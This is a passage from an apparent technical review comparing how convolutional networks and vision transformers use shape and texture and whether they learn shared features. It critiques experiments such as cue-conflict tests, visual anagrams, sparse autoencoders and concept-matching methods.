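A network can also contain information about shape without using it. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the last grid of an ordinary ResNet-50. The probes identified an image's shape category 66.2% of the time and its texture category 80.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

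In 2021, two groups, led by Muhammad Muzammal Naseer and Shikhar Tuli, reported that ViTs are less biased towards texture than CNNs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite both for the view that global attention is the reason. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, reran the test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes allowed as answers and found a shape bias of 34% for ViT-B and 19% for ResNet-50. But Inception-v3, a CNN from 2015, had 56%, and the ViT had trained with stronger augmentation than the CNNs. Both facts make global attention a less convincing explanation.

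### Problems with the images and the score

Style transfer copies small shapes along with texture. In one image that Burgert and colleagues point to, a boat repainted with the "texture" of chairs contains recognisable pieces of chairs, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to those shapes. The texture also fills the background, while the object's shape occupies only part of the image. A CNN that averages its last grid over all positions will therefore receive more evidence for the texture. The human score has a separate problem, because people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

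The background affects measured shape bias. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture around the object and left the object unchanged. Shape bias rose consistently across 86 models. For ordinary networks, it rose about as much as it does with training on stylised images, though the networks had not changed.

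People also find many of the textures hard to recognise. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 22 people tried to name both cues in each image and got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. The original 95.9% may therefore partly reflect unclear textures. When all 1,000 classes were allowed, a group of CNNs predicted the shape's class in 4% of images and the texture's in 21%. About three quarters of their answers matched neither cue, so shape bias left them out.

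Networks with very different abilities can also have the same ratio. A network that correctly identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

### Removing one cue at a time

How a network classifies images with conflicting cues may not show which cues it relies on in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, weakened one cue at a time, and measured how much accuracy remained.

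- To disrupt *global shape*, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. This breaks up the overall outline but leaves many parts of the object whole.
- To disrupt *local shape*, they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. This breaks up the parts as well, while most of the texture survives inside the pieces.
- To weaken *texture*, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
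- To remove *colour*, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, but they chose from written category names and had an extra button for images they couldn't make out. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
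| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 | |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 | 25.6 million |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 | 25.6 million |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 | 28.6 million |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 | 86.6 million |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 | 86.6 million |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 87.8 million |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 | 86.6 million |

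The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape, even though texture remained in the pieces. With modern training, the same architecture kept 62% after shuffling, almost as much as the ViT's 64%. The ViT was somewhat less affected by the texture filter, which fits tests on filtered images in which ViTs depended less on high frequencies than CNNs did.

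These comparisons don't isolate the effect of attention. The ViT has more than three times as many parameters as the ResNet-50, and it was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. CLIP's training set was larger still. DeiT and Swin had no extra training data and still kept about ten points more than the ResNet-50 with modern training when local shape was missing, but they too are more than three times its size.

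Modern training doesn't help every CNN equally. EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape, even though it was trained on both JFT-300M and ImageNet. But it may have been at a disadvantage because its training images were 456 pixels wide, about twice the width of the test images.

Shuffling also creates straight seams between pieces, and the seams alone may confuse a network. Burgert and colleagues checked this by copying the seams onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the modern ResNet-50 kept 55% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 34% with full shuffling, so the seams could account for about two thirds of its loss. ConvNeXtV2, a later version of ConvNeXt, kept 91% and 35%, so the seams account for little of its loss. The check covered three CNNs and no ViT, so part of the gap between the families in the shuffling test could come from sensitivity to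 artificial edges.

Modern training may also prepare networks for this particular test, because it often involves erasing rectangles from images or pasting in pieces of other images, and both resemble cutting a photograph into blocks. A network trained this way may tolerate seams and misplaced pieces better without using a wider range of cues in ordinary photographs.

### The same pieces, two animals

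Doshi and colleagues used *visual anagrams* to test whether models rely on overall shape. Each anagram has 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. They made the anagrams with an image generator that starts from random noise and improves the picture in small steps. At each step, the generator computes one correction towards the wolf in the first arrangement and another towards the elephant in the second, then applies both to the shared pieces.

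The two images of a pair contain the same pieces, so a network can't use the texture inside the pieces to tell which animal each image shows. It gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both animals. With nine animals, random guessing succeeds on 1/9 × 1/9 of the pairs, or about 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, this score can't rise merely because a network ignores texture.

| Model | Training | Pairs recognised, out of 72 | Score |
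|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, three versions | Labels | 1 to 4 | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Self-supervised | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Image-text matching | 56 | 77.8% |

BagNets are ResNets modified so that no unit can respond to a window wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The 33-pixel version reaches 61.3% accuracy on ImageNet, which shows that a network can classify many ordinary photographs from small details alone. It fails on the anagrams, which suggests that fine details where two pieces meet don't reveal the animal. But the pieces are 64 pixels wide before cropping, so a network with larger windows might still recognise a part that spans two pieces, such as a face, without combining the whole outline.

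The ResNet-50 and the ViT trained on labels differ by only five pairs, too few to establish a difference between the architectures. The two ViT-B/16 models differ by 39 pairs, although their ImageNet accuracies are close (76.4% for the one trained on labels and 75.0% for SigLIP). The differences between SigLIP and the supervised ViT therefore matter far more here than the choice between convolution and attention. The training objective could explain the gap, but SigLIP also trained on many more images and answered by matching images to written descriptions of the categories, while the supervised models used ImageNet classifiers.

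Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The retrained networks learned to ignore texture without getting much better at recognising how an object's parts fit together.

### Where a ViT combines distant parts

To find out how a ViT recognises the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in selected layers of DINOv2's ViT-B/14, which divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. One mask let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, and the other only to patches farther away. The CLS token could still attend to everything.

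Allowing only nearby patches changed the final CLS token substantially and lowered the anagram score. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and much weaker in the first and last ones. Allowing only distant patches changed little. This suggests that the model combines distant parts of an object mainly in its middle layers. Raghu and colleagues had also found that a ViT's effective receptive fields become much more global about halfway through the network.

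The first mask is more severe than the second. An interior patch has 13 patches within two steps, including itself, so the first mask blocks 243 of the 256 patches and the second blocks only 13. The first would probably do more damage even if distance didn't matter. A fairer comparison would use a second mask that also leaves only 13 patches visible. The unequal numbers can't easily explain why the damage is greatest in the middle layers, though, because the researchers applied the same mask at every depth.

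Blocking distant patches had a smaller effect on the ViT-B/16 trained on labels. This model recognised few anagrams to begin with, so its score had less room to fall, but its CLS token also changed less. The model therefore seems to rely less on combining distant parts.

The masks don't work on CNNs, so Doshi and colleagues compared internal vectors instead. In ResNet-50, images made of the same pieces had more similar vectors than images made of different pieces, through the last layer, and sharing a category added only slightly to the similarity. In EVA-CLIP, a very large ViT trained with captions, category began to affect similarity just after the midpoint, and by the end shared pieces no longer did. The two models differ in size, data and objective as well as architecture, so a modern ResNet trained with captions would be a better comparison.

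### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues designed a replacement for the cue-conflict test, with shape and texture in separate images. For shape, they chose ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses, and drew the objects as white outlines on black. For texture, they chose ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries, and filled each image with shuffled patches from inside the object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

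The score uses the rank r<sub>i</sub> of the correct class among all the classes the network can choose from:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

An image contributes 1 if the correct class comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Shape and texture have separate scores, so a network can do well on both.

| Model | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
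| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, random crops only | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Kim and colleagues don't compare CNNs with transformers on these scores, because the CNNs in their architecture comparison were trained with only random crops, while the transformers also had augmentations that mix images. But they also tested eight ResNet-50s trained with mixing, and all eight had higher shape sensitivity than ViT-B. This contradicts the idea that a ResNet must be worse at using shape, though it doesn't prove that ResNets are better at it, because the training recipes still differ in other ways.

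Separate scores also show that one result from the old test was misleading. One way to make a network more robust is to train it on images with small changes designed to cause errors. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest such changes had a shape bias of about 90% on the cue-conflict images. On the new test, its shape sensitivity was 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50, and its texture sensitivity was also lower.

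The new test also has weaknesses. Shape and texture come from different categories, so a network that is good at recognising hourglasses will seem to favour shape. White outlines on black also look very different from ordinary photographs, the same problem that made results on the earlier line drawings hard to interpret. CNNs still named the correct class for 46% of the outlines on average, but a low score may partly reflect unfamiliarity with this kind of image.

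The case for the test is also partly circular. Kim and colleagues validated it by checking that training methods they expected to favour shape raised the preference for shape it measured. They criticise the suppression method for not showing this rise, but that is a flaw only if their expectation is right, and training meant to encourage the use of shape may fail to do so. Their own test also failed to show the expected pattern when the categories were less distinctive.

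### Do ViTs see textures more as people do?

The tests so far measure which cue leads a network to its answer. Networks could also differ in how they represent textures when there is no object to recognise. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*. They started with 5,640 photographs of textures and generated three synthetic versions of each, from simple black-and-white patterns to realistic colour images. They then compared three transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT) with one CNN, VGG-19, using information imbalance, the neighbour-based measure that Mahaut and Baroni had applied to layers.

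The three transformers arranged each set of textures in similar ways. VGG-19's arrangements matched theirs only weakly for synthetic textures, better for photographs of textures, and best for photographs of objects. In the transformers, but not in VGG-19, the more realistic synthetic textures also had nearly the same neighbours as the photographs they came from.

Fifty-one people saw three textures for a fifth of a second and picked the odd one out. The types of texture that people confused most often were also those the transformers represented most alike. The correlations between human accuracy and the models' imbalance scores were 0.94 to 0.96 for the transformers and 0.66 for VGG-19. However, each correlation rests on only six pairs of texture types, too few to distinguish 0.66 reliably from 0.96.

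How the researchers processed the networks' outputs may also explain much of the difference. For the transformers, they averaged each layer's tokens, which discards the location of each detail, and clipped extreme values. They describe neither step for VGG-19. If its grids kept their positions, two images with the same pattern in different places would score as unrelated, even if the network had detected the pattern in both.

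One of the synthetic sets makes this explanation more plausible. The algorithm behind it, by Gatys and colleagues, uses VGG-19 itself. For each pair of channels i and j in a layer, it computes

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{m} F_{im}F_{jm},$$

where F<sub>im</sub> is the value of channel i at position m. The sum runs over all positions, so G records which channels are active together but not where. The algorithm then adjusts a random image until its G matches that of the original photograph. VGG-19 therefore contains a description in which the photograph and its synthetic version are nearly identical. The comparison didn't use that description, so its low score for VGG-19 can't show that the network fails to capture the shared texture.

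De Paolis and colleagues suggest that architecture may be the main reason for the difference, and expect other CNNs to resemble VGG-19. This remains untested because the study included only one CNN. They also state that all four models share ImageNet as training data, but CLIP learned from captioned images and DINOv2 from a separate collection of 142 million images. A simple first check would be to average a ConvNeXt's grid the same way as the ViTs' tokens.

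### What the architecture predicts

The claim that CNNs rely on texture and ViTs on shape holds reasonably well when some older CNNs are compared with later, more heavily trained ViTs, but it isn't a reliable rule about convolution and attention. With modern training, a ResNet-50 loses about as much accuracy as a supervised ViT when local shape is missing, and it can be more sensitive to outlines. The best results on overall arrangement come from ViTs trained with captions or without labels, while supervised ViTs are much weaker at this.

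Architecture matters when it limits how far information can travel across an image. A BagNet can't compare parts that are too far apart to fit in one of its windows. Among the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, those with larger theoretical windows also had higher shape sensitivity (correlation 0.94). But a ResNet-50's window covers the whole image, so this limit doesn't distinguish it from a ViT.

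The subject of the images can matter as much as the network. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical and satellite images with the same basic augmentations. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, while the satellite models depended more on texture than the others did. On a set of skin lesion images, smoothing away texture had relatively little effect. An auditor of a skin-cancer model should therefore test that model on its own images by converting them to greyscale, smoothing their surfaces and shuffling their pieces, and should check separately whether the seams between shuffled pieces affect the results. A large drop in performance after the greyscale conversion, for example, would justify testing whether the model's answers change with the lighting or the camera.

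## Do the two families learn the same features?

A *feature* is a property of images, such as a colour, a stripe pattern or a dog's snout, that some part of a network responds to. That part can be a single unit, such as a CNN channel, or a weighted combination of many units. Whole-layer scores such as CKA don't show which features two networks share. A middling score can mean that half the features match closely or that all of them match loosely. Comparing features one by one can tell these cases apart, but researchers first have to find out what each unit or combination responds to.

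### Drawing what a unit responds to

*Feature visualisation* creates an image that makes a chosen unit as active as possible. It starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise its activity, and repeats. Researchers had long used this on CNNs when *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* adapted it to ViTs. The method looks for the image

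$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\ \sum_{k}\sum_{p} f_p\big(a_k(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

where f<sub>p</sub> is the unit's value at patch p and a<sub>k</sub>(x) is a copy of the image with small random shifts, colour changes and noise. TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so subtracting it discourages speckled images.

This failed on the queries, keys and values of the attention layers. The resulting images were full of fine, meaningless patterns and looked much the same for early and deep layers. It worked on the middle of each MLP, where the ViT briefly expands a token from 768 numbers to 3,072. The researchers suggest that 768 numbers are too few for the network's features, so each number mixes several. Another possible reason is that rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way leaves their dot products unchanged, so features needn't line up with single numbers.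 In the middle of the MLP, as in a CNN channel, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so features are more likely to line up with single numbers.

Visualizations of features in a ViT-B/32 progressed from edges and textures in early layers to parts and then whole objects, the same order researchers had already seen in CNNs. Training on captions added more abstract features. One unit in CLIP's ViT responded to skulls, tombstones and bloody weapons, and another to disco balls, record players and loudspeakers. ViTs trained on labels had features for single objects or common backgrounds instead, so this difference comes from training.

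The researchers also plotted where in a photograph each unit was active. A unit in layer 5 responded to the gravel around a lizard but not to the lizard. In the last layer, activity spread almost evenly over the image. When they applied the CLS token's classifier to one final patch token at a time, without retraining it, accuracy averaged 75.75%, compared with 84.20% for the CLS token. This conflicts with Raghu and colleagues' finding that late patch tokens still correspond to their own locations and predict the class poorly. The two groups used different ViTs and tests, so a reader would need to check a particular model before treating its last-layer feature map as a map of the image.

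### Putting words to units

Judging pictures by eye is slow and subjective. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect, an automatic three-step method, to label units with words.

1. CLIP scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of about 113,000 images.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method records how active each unit is.
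3. Each unit gets the word that best fits the images that activate it most, with a penalty for words that fit most images anyway.

They applied this to a ResNet-50 and four ViTs of the same size: a supervised ViT, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. In both families, colour words dominated the first layers, texture words were common in the middle layers, and words for objects, animals and plants dominated the last layers. Many early units had the same label. For example, 19 units in the supervised ViT's first layer were labelled "green".

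The families differed most in the middle layers, where the ResNet-50 had more texture labels and the ViTs had more labels for objects and natural things. This fits the older view that CNNs favour texture, but it's weak evidence that architecture causes the difference. The ResNet-50 was trained on a smaller dataset than the supervised ViT or DINOv2. The ViTs also differed from one another, and nearly half of MAE's labelled units in the middle layers had texture labels.

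The labels leave out many of each network's units. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only units whose label fitted better than average for their layer, which left about 320 of the 768 units in a typical ViT layer. In an earlier user study of CLIP-Dissect, people judged 55% to 80% of its descriptions fitting. Two units with the same label may also respond to different images, so similar labels don't prove that two networks have the same features.

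Labels can also change when a model learns a new task. After Dorszewski and colleagues retrained three of the ViTs to classify blood cells, colour and texture labels became more common and object labels became less common. Someone auditing a medical model therefore can't rely on feature labels from the general-purpose model it started from.

### Matching single units

A more direct approach is to look for units in different networks that respond to the same places in the same images, without using words to describe them. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) did this with three ResNet-50s (one trained on labels, one with DINO and one with CLIP), two ViTs (one trained with DINO and one with MAE) and several image generators.

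For each pair of units, the method resizes their activation maps to the same grid and correlates them over all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches. To link many networks, it matches each one to the same generator and keeps the generator units that have a partner in every network. Finally, it groups units that respond alike.

With 1,600 generated images, this method typically found about 50 shared concepts, including outlines, the colour red, heads and hands. A ViT-B has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 hidden units in its MLPs, so these concepts probably cover a small part of the network. But the matching requirement is strict, since a single missing match rules out a concept. The method also discards everything unmatched, so it can't show what is unique to a CNN or a ViT.

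Some matches may be accidental. The most strongly correlated pair of units always passes the mutual-match test, even if the correlation is weak, so the method finds at least one match between any two networks. Running it on untrained networks would show how many matches to expect by chance. Correlated units can also both respond to context rather than to the object itself. In a photograph of a dog with its mouth closed, a matched pair of "tongue" units became active where the tongue would usually be.

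### Predicting one network's concepts from another

Networks can spread a feature over many units, and matching single units would miss such a feature. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) therefore compares combinations of units. Its method, RSVC, works on one object class at a time.

1. It cuts images of the class into 16 patches each, enlarges the patches and runs them through network 1. The last layer before the classifier gives a matrix A₁ with one row per patch.
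2. It splits this matrix into two smaller ones, A₁ ≈ U₁W₁. Each of the ten rows of W₁ is a *concept*, a pattern of activity across units. U₁ records how strongly each concept is present in each patch.
3. It runs the same patches through network 2 to get A₂ and trains a linear map B to predict U₁ from A₂ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert A_2B-U_1\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert B\rVert_1.$$

The second term keeps the number of units used in each prediction small. A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths on new images.

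As a check, one ResNet-18 was trained to associate a pink square with a species of duck, and another was trained to ignore the square. The second network's activity couldn't predict the first's pink-square concept (the score was about 0), but it predicted two of the first's other concepts with high scores.

Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-S of similar accuracy (79.8% and 81.3%). Most concepts had scores above 0.6, but each network had some that the other lacked. The ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. When this concept was predicted from the ViT-S's activity, the predictions were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people. The ViT-S had a concept for strawberries among other fruit, which the ResNet-50's activity couldn't predict. They also compared layers and found that roughly the first half of the ResNet best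 matched the first third of the ViT, which supports the similar finding by Raghu and colleagues.

These unique concepts don't show a difference between the families, because networks within the same family also had concepts that the other lacked. A ResNet-50 combined rugby players' arms with the ball in a way that a ResNet-18 didn't, and a ViT-L had a concept for whales floating level at the surface that a ViT-S lacked. The ViT-S, unlike the ResNet-50, had first trained on the larger ImageNet, so its fruit concept may come from the extra data.

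The share of common concepts also depends on how many concepts the method extracts from each layer. When the researchers extracted 20 concepts per class instead of ten, the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately. The finding that most concepts are shared therefore applies to the ten broad patterns that best summarise each class.

### One dictionary for several models

Sparse autoencoders can divide a layer much more finely. They rewrite a vector of activations h as a longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then reconstruct h from that list. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the standard form for a ViT, which apart from notation is

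$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+c,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

W<sub>e</sub>, W<sub>d</sub>, b and c are learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W<sub>d</sub> is one entry in the dictionary of features. The first part of the loss ℒ penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. With λ = 0.1, for example, a feature of strength 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so using it lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. A common variant drops the strength penalty and keeps only the K largest values of z.

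Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, extended this variant to several models at once. Every model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same list of 6,144 features. At each training step, one randomly chosen model i encodes a batch of images into feature strengths Z<sup>(i)</sup>, and the decoders D<sup>(j)</sup> of all M models try to reconstruct their own activations A<sup>(j)</sup> from it:

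$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{universal}}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\big\rVert_F.$$

The F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If feature 12 stands for "yellow" in one model, this loss pushes it to stand for "yellow" in the others too.

More than 1,000 features, including colours, thin wiry objects and dog faces, were active about equally often in DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on labels. But they weren't always active on the same patches. Roughly the 100 most important features were active in all three models together in 50% to 80% of cases, and the proportion fell steadily for less important features. A few features belonged almost entirely to one model. DINOv2 had some for converging perspective lines and the corners of boxes, while SigLIP had one for both star shapes and the written word "star".

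All three models are transformers, so these results show how much ViTs share under different training, but not whether CNNs share it too. Adding a ConvNeXt to the dictionary would be the obvious next step. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) compared four models concept by concept and again found universal concepts, but those models were also all ViTs.

### How the methods favour shared features

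A universal dictionary has a limited number of entries, and an entry that helps to reconstruct activations from three models reduces the loss more than one that helps with a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards shared concepts. They also trained a separate autoencoder on each model and checked whether the universal features appeared in it. Only 38% had a close match in the supervised ViT's autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Random vectors had no close matches, so the overlap isn't due to chance. A more useful baseline would be two autoencoders trained separately on the same model, which would show how much of the mismatch comes from the joint training.

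They also report that the most important features are the most universal, with a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's importance and how often all three models activate it together. This correlation is partly a result of how the two quantities are measured. Importance depends on a feature's average strength, and a feature that is active more often tends to have both a higher average and more chances to be active in all three models.

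A method can also be biased toward differences. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) presents a method that filters out what two models have in common to expose their differences. Neither its results nor a list of Rosetta neurons can show how similar two models are overall.

Two networks can use a feature differently even when it matches perfectly. Suppose two skin-cancer models both have a feature that is active on rulers, with a strength of 3 for some image. If one model's classifier gives the feature a weight of 2 and the other's gives it a weight of 0, the ruler adds 6 to the first model's score for cancer and nothing to the second's. The feature could still count as shared under all three matching methods. RSVC does measure a concept's importance, but only in the network the concept came from. To compare how the models use the feature, an auditor can set it to zero in each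 one and see how much the answers change. Tracing how features combine into an answer requires circuit analysis.

### Are all models converging?

Shared features are often cited in support of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on one statistical model of the world, whatever their architecture or type of data. The test by Gröger and colleagues supports this mainly for nearest neighbours, the inputs that a model represents as most similar. After they corrected for chance, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They compared vision models with language models, so this doesn't test whether CNNs and ViTs converge.

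Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test across architectures in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which covered 162 vision models, including 99 CNNs and 51 transformers. For each model, they measured how similar 22,248 photographs of objects were to one another in the second-to-last layer. They then summarised these similarities with 50 *dimensions*, each giving how strongly every photograph belongs to some group. They matched the dimensions one to one between models and scored each by how well it recurred in the others, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

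The best dimension scored 0.54, well below the practical maximum of about 0.84, which is what repeated runs on the same model typically reached. Untrained networks scored near zero, so the agreement comes from training. This check matters because untrained networks can score high on other similarity measures. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612).

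Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet labels, architecture had no significant effect on how universal a model's dimensions were. It explained an estimated 7% of the variation, with a range from roughly zero to 29%, so a moderate effect is still possible. The universality score also averages over all the other models, most of which are CNNs, so a dimension found only in CNNs could score fairly well. Equal averages therefore don't prove that CNNs and ViTs share the same dimensions.

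One smaller result suggests a difference between the families. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated control tasks, using several existing vision encoders. The versions built on ViTs became more alike during training, while the one built on a ResNet remained different. However, the reference model was also a ViT, and a single ResNet can't represent all CNNs.

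Mahner and colleagues also asked people to describe the photographs that scored highest on each dimension. People found no common theme in 4% of the most universal dimensions, and most of the rest grouped objects by meaning. People found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions. Yet the less universal dimensions contributed just as much to a model's overall pattern of similarities. This contradicts the claim that the most important features are the most universal, at least for this measure of importance.

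The result also suggests that methods based on nameable features make networks look more alike than they are, because networks tend to share the features people can name. An auditor who finds the same recognisable features in a ResNet and a ViT can conclude that both have learned many of the same visual categories. The features people can't name may still lead the models to different answers, so the auditor also needs to compare how they behave on the relevant images.

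## Do the differences come from the architecture or from the training?

Many comparisons can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training, because the CNN is usually the older network and was trained differently. The ViT has often learned from more images, with a different objective or with stronger augmentation. De Paolis and colleagues, for example, write that they controlled for size, task, training objective and architecture when they compared texture representations. But VGG-19 was both their only CNN and their only network trained to classify images, so the gap between it and the three transformers could come from its architecture or its training.

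*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how DeiT, a ViT, learns to imitate a pretrained CNN through an extra token. The paper also notes that ResNets trained with modern methods classify about as accurately as ViTs.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The simplest such experiment trains each architecture with each recipe. Suppose the four networks recognise these percentages of a set of shapes (the numbers are invented):

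| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 30 | 60 |
| ViT | 40 | 70 |

A CNN trained with the old recipe and a ViT trained with the new one differ by 40 points, but the recipe accounts for 30 of them and the architecture for only 10. If the ViT scored 20 with the old recipe, it would be 10 points worse than the CNN under that recipe and 10 points better under the new one. The effect of the architecture would then depend on the recipe. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found something similar in their tests, where a small ViT overtook a ResNet-50 only with more training images.

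A full experiment would also match the networks' sizes and repeat the training from several random starting points. It would then swap one component at a time, because "architecture" covers normalisation, skip connections and pooling as well as convolution or attention.

Existing studies control for some of the differences in training. Raghu and colleagues trained both families on the same images. Wu and colleagues also used a single dataset, and compared CNNs and transformers trained with and without labels. They treated ConvNeXt and Swin as separate families because each combines features of CNNs and transformers. However, models trained on the same dataset can still differ in augmentation, optimiser and length of training, and published models often do.

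Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, matched more of the training. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, both with Adam, and used CKA to measure how each layer's representations changed during training. Most of the ViT's layers changed together, once when the network began to memorise unusual examples and again when it fitted all its training data. The ResNet's layers changed at different times. This difference probably comes from the architecture, although the ViT is also several times larger.

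Another of their results depended on architecture and training together. Once the ResNet had fitted its training data using the Adam optimiser, its first layer resembled its untrained state more than its state at the best earlier stopping point. This didn't happen in the ViT, or in the ResNet when it was trained with SGD, an older optimiser.

### Combining evidence from several parts

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) traced one difference between transformers and convolutional networks to a specific component. They divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches each and blurred all but a few. For each photograph, they searched for small sets of visible patches that kept the network's confidence at 90% or more of its original level. Such a set is a *minimal sufficient explanation* if no smaller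 part of it also meets that threshold. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the *sub-explanations*, the reduced sets that kept at least half the confidence.

A network with many sub-explanations is *compositional*. It adds up evidence from many parts of the image, so losing one part lowers its confidence only slightly. A *disjunctive* network can recognise an object from any of several small sets of parts, but its confidence drops quickly when a set is incomplete. For example, it might recognise a dog from either the eyes and nose or the ears and tail, but not from the nose and tail.

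These are the averages per image for seven of the networks:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Explanations | Patches in each | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 76.1% | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, modern training (C2) | 80.0% | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
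| DeiT-S, distilled from a CNN | 81.2% | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256, distilled from a CNN | 81.6% | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Modern training gave the ResNet-50 more explanations, but it was still far less compositional than DeiT-S, which has almost the same accuracy. ConvNeXt, which has no attention, behaved like the transformers. Training DeiT-S by distillation from a CNN closed most of the gap between it and the ResNets, so a ViT can be disjunctive too. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain these differences. When Jiang and colleagues trained several networks three times each, Swin-T averaged 6,349 sub-explanations and a modern ResNet-50 averaged 214.

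But the counts probably exaggerate the difference. A set of six patches has 62 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of twenty has over a million, so a few images with large sets can dominate an average. Replacing hidden patches with plain grey instead of blurring them also reduced Swin-T's count to 1,374 and ConvNeXt's to 769, but the older ResNet-50's only to 234. Swin-T's count fell from about 24 times ResNet-50's to about 6 times. Blurred patches still contain broad patterns of light and colour, which ViTs may use better than older CNNs do.

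### The effect of normalisation

To find out why ConvNeXt behaved like a transformer, Jiang and colleagues changed its parts and made similar changes to Swin. They first reduced the area that each layer covers, then replaced *layer normalisation*, which both networks normally use, with one of two alternatives. These are the numbers of sub-explanations:

| Version | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
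| Original | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller windows | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller windows, group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller windows, batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

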